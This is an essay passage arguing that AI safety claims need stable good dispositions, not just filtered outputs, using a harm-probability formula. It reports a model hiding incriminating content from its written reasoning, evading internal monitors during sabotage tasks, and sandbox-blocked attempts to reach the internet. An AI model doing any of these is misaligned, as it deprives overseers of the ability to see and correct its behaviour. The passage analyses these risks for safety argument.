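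### The view that only outputs can do harm

Some people would leave dispositions out of the safety argument. They argue that a model can do harm only through the text it produces or the actions it takes, so a disposition that never affects either is harmless. On this view, a provider should measure outputs, block the dangerous ones and leave the question of a model's real values to philosophers.

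The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. A safety claim has to rule out future harms, mostly in circumstances that nobody has tested. Past outputs help predict those harms only if something stable in the system, called a disposition, connects the two. This supports Zare's demand for stable dispositions as well as approved outputs. Stability alone is not enough, though, because a system could pursue indefensible ends just as stably.

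A better version of the outputs-only view relies on blocking. If a filter or sandbox stops every harmful output, the model's dispositions make no difference to the public. The strength of this defence depends on a conditional probability:

P(harm) = P(harmful attempt) × P(safeguards miss it | harmful attempt)

Suppose a model makes a harmful attempt in one task in 1,000 and the safeguards miss one attempt in 100. Harm then occurs once in 100,000 tasks. But if the model makes the kinds of attempts that the safeguards handle badly, and the safeguards miss half of them, harm occurs once in 2,000 tasks. The miss rate therefore depends on the model as well as on the safeguards. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the company's internal monitors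 during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

The two views differ most in practice over blocked attempts. thezvi argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. Suppose a sandbox stops 1,000 attempts to reach the internet during training. Someone who counts only harmful outputs records no incidents, while someone interested in dispositions records 1,000. If the company later gives the model internet access for a customer's task, the second count better predicts what the model will do.
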